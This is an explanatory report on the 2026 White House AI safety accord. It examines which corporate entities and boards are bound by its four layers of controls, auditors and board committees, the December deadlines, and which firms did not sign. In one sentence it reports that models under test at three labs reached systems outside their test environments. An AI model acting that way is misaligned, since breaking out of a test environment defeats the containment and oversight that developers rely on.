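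| Signatory buys a non-signatory | Nvidia and Hugging Face, announced September 2026 | No | Nvidia promised to keep the website open. No known statement on safety commitments. |
| Signatory's parent buys a non-signatory | SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | No | OpenAI moved to end Cursor's access to its models. No known statement on whether xAI's commitments apply. |
| Signatory reorganises | OpenAI, October 2025 | No | The lists still have "OpenAI". Two states set conditions that name the entities. No known statement on which entity holds the earlier promises. |

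## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it, so the title does not restrict the accord to a future kind of AI. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House commitments of 2023 had no signatures.

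Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, wrote the first draft. He reportedly had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, and circulated the draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped gather support. A text written that quickly was unlikely to address the difference between a parent company and its subsidiary.

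### Four layers on one page

The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Every company "training and deploying frontier models" should therefore have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
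2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. "An independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it might one day make sense to write these steps into law, but said that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That wording commits the companies rather than the six individuals, but it is less clear about which companies, since Elon Musk, one of the six, runs several.

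The accord does not define "frontier models", whereas the 2023 and Seoul commitments at least compare a model with the best in the industry or the company. It is therefore unclear whether the four layers apply to all of a signatory's large models or only to the newest one. The accord does specify that the controls must work during training as well as after release. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that models under test reached systems outside their test environments, and a commitment limited to released models would not have covered such incidents.

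The phrase "training and deploying" is hard to apply to corporate groups. In the invented group from earlier, LabCo might train a model and its sister company AppCo might release it. Neither does both, so on a literal reading neither needs the four layers. Only HoldCo does both, through its two subsidiaries. This is a reason to read "company" as the whole group, although the drafters probably just meant AI developers in general.

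### The names under the signatures

Each signature has a person's name and a company's name under it, according to Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026), a French article on what Musk signed. This makes the accord the only one of the four instruments with a published signature for each company. The company names are still everyday ones, though fuller names would not have been difficult to include. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), a report on a meeting in August, gave them for five of the companies, such as "Google LLC" and "Meta Platforms Inc."

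| Signer | Name on the signature page | Most likely legal entity | Board that would set up the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Google LLC | Probably Alphabet's |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Its own |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Meta Platforms Inc. | Its own |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Its own or the OpenAI Foundation's |
| Elon Musk | "XAI" | xAI LLC or a company above it | Probably SpaceX's |
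| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Nvidia Corp. | Its own |

Journalists again differed over whether to name Google or Alphabet. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* lists Alphabet among the signatories and calls Pichai its chief executive, while Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* calls him the chief executive of Google. Pichai holds both positions, but the company named under his signature is Google, so the accord provides little evidence that Alphabet signed.

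Five of the six signatories are chief executives of the companies they signed for. The sixth, Brockman, is OpenAI's president, as he was when he represented the company at the White House in July 2023. OpenAI's representatives later attended a meeting on how to carry out the accord, so the company seems to have accepted what he signed.

All six had a more general problem of authority. A chief executive can order staff to build controls, form a team and hire an auditor, which covers the first three layers. But under ordinary company law, a board of directors appoints its own committees and the chief executive answers to the board, so on the fourth layer the executives were promising something that their boards had to do. In practice this is a small obstacle at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, and a larger one at a company whose chief executive lacks that control.

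### Whose board has to act

The four layers resemble the way listed companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. In accounting, it is settled that the parent publishes accounts that include the subsidiaries it controls, and that the audit committee belongs to the parent's board. The accord has no rule on which entities count as part of the company.

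Signatories to the earlier White House and Seoul commitments could leave open indefinitely which company had signed, because those commitments didn't require any particular company's directors to act. Under the accord, someone has to decide which company's directors will sit on the committee. Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia each have one obvious board, but Google, xAI and OpenAI do not.

Google LLC is a limited liability company, so its owner can run it directly without a board of directors. The independent directors whom investors elect are on Alphabet's board. If "the board of directors" means an existing board with independent members, it is almost certainly Alphabet's. On that reading, a subsidiary has promised that its parent's board will do something, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Google cannot order Alphabet's directors to form a committee, although Pichai, as chief executive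 of both companies, is well placed to ask.

Alphabet's directors could oversee Google's models without Alphabet accepting the rest of the accord. They could also ask Waymo whether it was training a frontier model, but Waymo would not have promised any controls for the committee to review. Google could avoid involving Alphabet by creating its own board with outside members. Those members would know less about the rest of Alphabet, which could replace them at any time.

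xAI LLC, which issued xAI's safety framework in June, is a limited liability company, like Google LLC. A wholly owned subsidiary's board, if it has one, usually consists of the parent's managers, who would not be independent. SpaceX, the parent since February 2026, is now publicly listed, so US rules require it to have at least some independent directors for its audit committee. An independent committee would therefore most naturally be a committee of SpaceX's board. It could oversee Cursor as well as xAI, although xAI's signature alone would not require Cursor to have the other three layers.

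The committee's independence is harder to judge here because Musk probably controls SpaceX's shareholder votes, so its members would owe their seats to the person whose teams they were checking.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI already has a safety committee that can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI Group is the signatory, the accord's committee of "the board of directors" would, read literally, be a committee of the Group's own board. Requiring a second committee would be strange, because the existing one has more power than the accord asks for. It would make more sense for OpenAI to state publicly that the Foundation's committee fills this role, which would also confirm that the accord covers the Group's models.

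The accord does not require a company to announce which board has acted. Outsiders may learn more from the company's contract with its auditor, which names a client and describes what the auditor will examine. If the company published just those two details, outsiders would know which entity had accepted the accord and which models it covered.

### From "XAI" to SpaceX

Musk's place card at the lunch read "Space X, Tesla, X", according to Tesla Mag, but the name under his signature was "XAI". That brand name was already out of date. In late November a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), called Musk the chief executive of SpaceXAI. On 3 December the White House reported that officials had met the companies behind the accord, which it listed as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according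 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The simplest explanation is that the White House listed SpaceX because xAI had become part of that group. If Musk had carried out his plan to dissolve xAI by merging it into SpaceX, the commitment would now be SpaceX's and the list would be correct. Another possibility is that SpaceX agreed to replace xAI as the signatory. The White House may also have written "SpaceX" without considering which company was making the commitment, just as it wrote "Google" when the board that matters is Alphabet's.

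The statement shows that American officials looked to SpaceX to carry out the promise. It is also some evidence that SpaceX has adopted the promise, because SpaceX's representatives apparently attended a meeting about deadlines. SpaceX had said nothing comparable about the promises xAI made in Seoul and to the EU. But the list describes who attended a meeting, and it comes from the White House, not SpaceX. It cannot by itself turn xAI's signature into SpaceX's, and does not establish that the accord covers Cursor or a model trained by SpaceX's own engineers.

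Tesla, another of Musk's companies, did not sign, although its cars use xAI's model Grok. The accord covers Grok because of who trained it, but it would not cover a frontier model that Tesla trained for its own robots. The signature page lists only one company for Musk. It is better evidence of what the accord covers than the words "each of our companies", which might suggest broader coverage when read beside his place card.

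None of the published summaries of the accord mentions a rule for purchases, sales or mergers, and the accord is only a page long, with little room for one. If xAI changed its name or owner again, the companies and the White House would have to agree on which company was still committed, as they seem to have done informally in December.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines when the executives signed it. At the meeting on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the following dates, as CNA reported.

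| Step | Layer | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | First | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Form an internal team | Second | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | Third | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | First | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
| Board committee meets to review compliance | Fourth | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" |

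The weakest wording, "will aim," applies to the one step that executives cannot take themselves, which is having a board committee meet within two months. The wording may only reflect the difficulty of scheduling directors that quickly, but a careful lawyer would also use it for something that depends on a board. The White House wrote that the companies would aim to have a committee "of its board" meet, and the singular "its" implies one board for each company on the list. That fits SpaceX, but the board for Google is Alphabet's, and Alphabet is not on the list.

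Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to help decide which of the group's models and subsidiaries the standards should cover, though the month would be less useful if the company had already limited the auditor's contract to one lab.

The task force is probably the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created on 4 October and put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. The report would be a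 natural place to list each signatory's legal entity, board and auditor.

### Who did not sign

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined the earlier White House and Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Hindustan Times and Asianet Newsable report their absence without giving a reason, and neither company appears to have explained it publicly. There is no good evidence for any particular explanation, though they may have wanted more time, given how quickly the text came together, or objected to the board committee or the auditor.

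Of the seven companies on all three earlier lists, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the accord. Cohere and IBM were among the four that did not. Some other guests at the lunch had less reason to sign, such as the chip maker AMD, which is not known mainly for training models. Palantir had joined the 2023 commitments, but its executives attended the lunch without signing.

OpenAI's signature should cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft resells, which reduces the gap left by Microsoft's absence. The accord does not cover the models that Microsoft and Amazon train themselves. Both companies published safety frameworks after Seoul that apply to their frontier models, but neither has agreed under the accord to an outside auditor or a board committee for those models.

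Zuckerberg defended the accord by writing on X that "the leaders of every major American lab" had committed to it. That is true only if neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a major lab, which would be surprising, since the US and British governments both sought them out as frontier developers. He made a stronger defence to reporters, according to Stan, saying that the accord was a start and that the whole industry could join it. More companies could sign the same page, although it has no procedure for joining.

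Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thinks AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring describes the result as a light regulatory approach. A company that polices itself chooses which parts of its business to police, and because the accord has no penalties and no duty to publish, outsiders may never find out that a subsidiary was left out. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety, Asianet Newsable reported. To turn the four layers into law, Congress would have to define which company owes each duty. For Google, it would have to choose between the subsidiary that signed and the parent whose directors would provide the oversight.
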